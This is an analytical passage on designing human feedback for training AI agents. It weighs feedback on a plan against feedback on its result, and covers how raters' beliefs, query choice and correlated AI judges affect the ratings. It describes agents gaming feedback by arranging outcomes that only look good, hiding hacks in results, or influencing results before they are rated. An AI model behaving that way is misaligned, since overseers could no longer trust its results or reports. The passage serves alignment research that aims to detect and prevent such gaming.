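*MONA* criticises hindsight feedback because it can reward an agent for arranging outcomes that only look good. The loan experiment supports this, but there the frozen model read the summary, so the summary could change the outcome that earned approval. In the television example, the chatbot's description can't change whether the television has 8K resolution.

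Each method can catch failures that the other misses. If the cleaning robot proposes to sweep dust under a rug, a person asked beforehand will object, while a person shown the finished room will see a clean floor. If the robot proposes to clean behind the fridge and then does not do it, the proposal sounds fine, and a person will discover the failure only by looking behind the fridge afterward. Early feedback works when people understand the plan, and later feedback works when they can check a result that the model has not been able to disguise.

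Delaying feedback is most justified when people need time to find out whether advice was good. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ratings collected during a conversation can miss consequences that appear only after the person has acted on the advice. Cursor is also moving towards later feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect coding agents to work for hours before a user sees the result, and think that ratings of complete results will be less frequent but clearer. However, the agent will have had hours to influence those results before they are rated, which is the situation MONA was designed to avoid.

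A developer could collect ratings of both the plan and its result, and investigate where they disagree. If people dislike a plan but praise its result, the plan may be excellent in a way they didn't foresee, or it may contain a hack they didn't detect in the result. Someone would still have to find out which, because training only on the rating of the result would reinforce the plan in either case.

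### The price of asking about something else

People who judge an action that nobody has taken have to guess how well the agent would act afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions changed those beliefs. In simulated experiments, assuming that the agent would act perfectly was often a mistake. Developers could tell raters how capable the current model is, but they would have to keep this information up to date during training. If a model seems more capable than it is, raters could also approve plans that it will fail to finish.

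People can judge only some situations, so the developer's choice of which to ask about also matters. *Query-policy Misalignment In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* finds that questions chosen to improve the reward predictor overall may do little for the agent, because they concern behaviour far from its current policy. The agent learned from less feedback when the questions concerned behaviour close to that policy.

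Meta rebuilt part of its training data from recent conversations for every new version, and Cursor tries to train each version of Composer only on that version's own interactions. Using recent interactions makes learning more efficient, but it also concentrates the feedback on situations that the model helped create. As a compromise similar to decoupled approval, Meta could take recent conversations and ask outside raters to evaluate replies that the users never saw. Meta would still need some feedback on conversations that the chatbot had not steered.

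Adding raters doesn't help if they all overlook the same thing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that learning from human feedback assumes raters can recognise good performance. AI judges can handle far more cases, but several judges built from one model may make the same mistakes. Meta checked new versions of its characters with two predictors, one that scored single replies and another that compared pairs. Using both can expose a reply that exploits a quirk of one predictor. But both started from the same language model and learned from the same human comparisons. If the raters had consistently mistaken confidence for knowledge, both predictors would probably have learned the same error.
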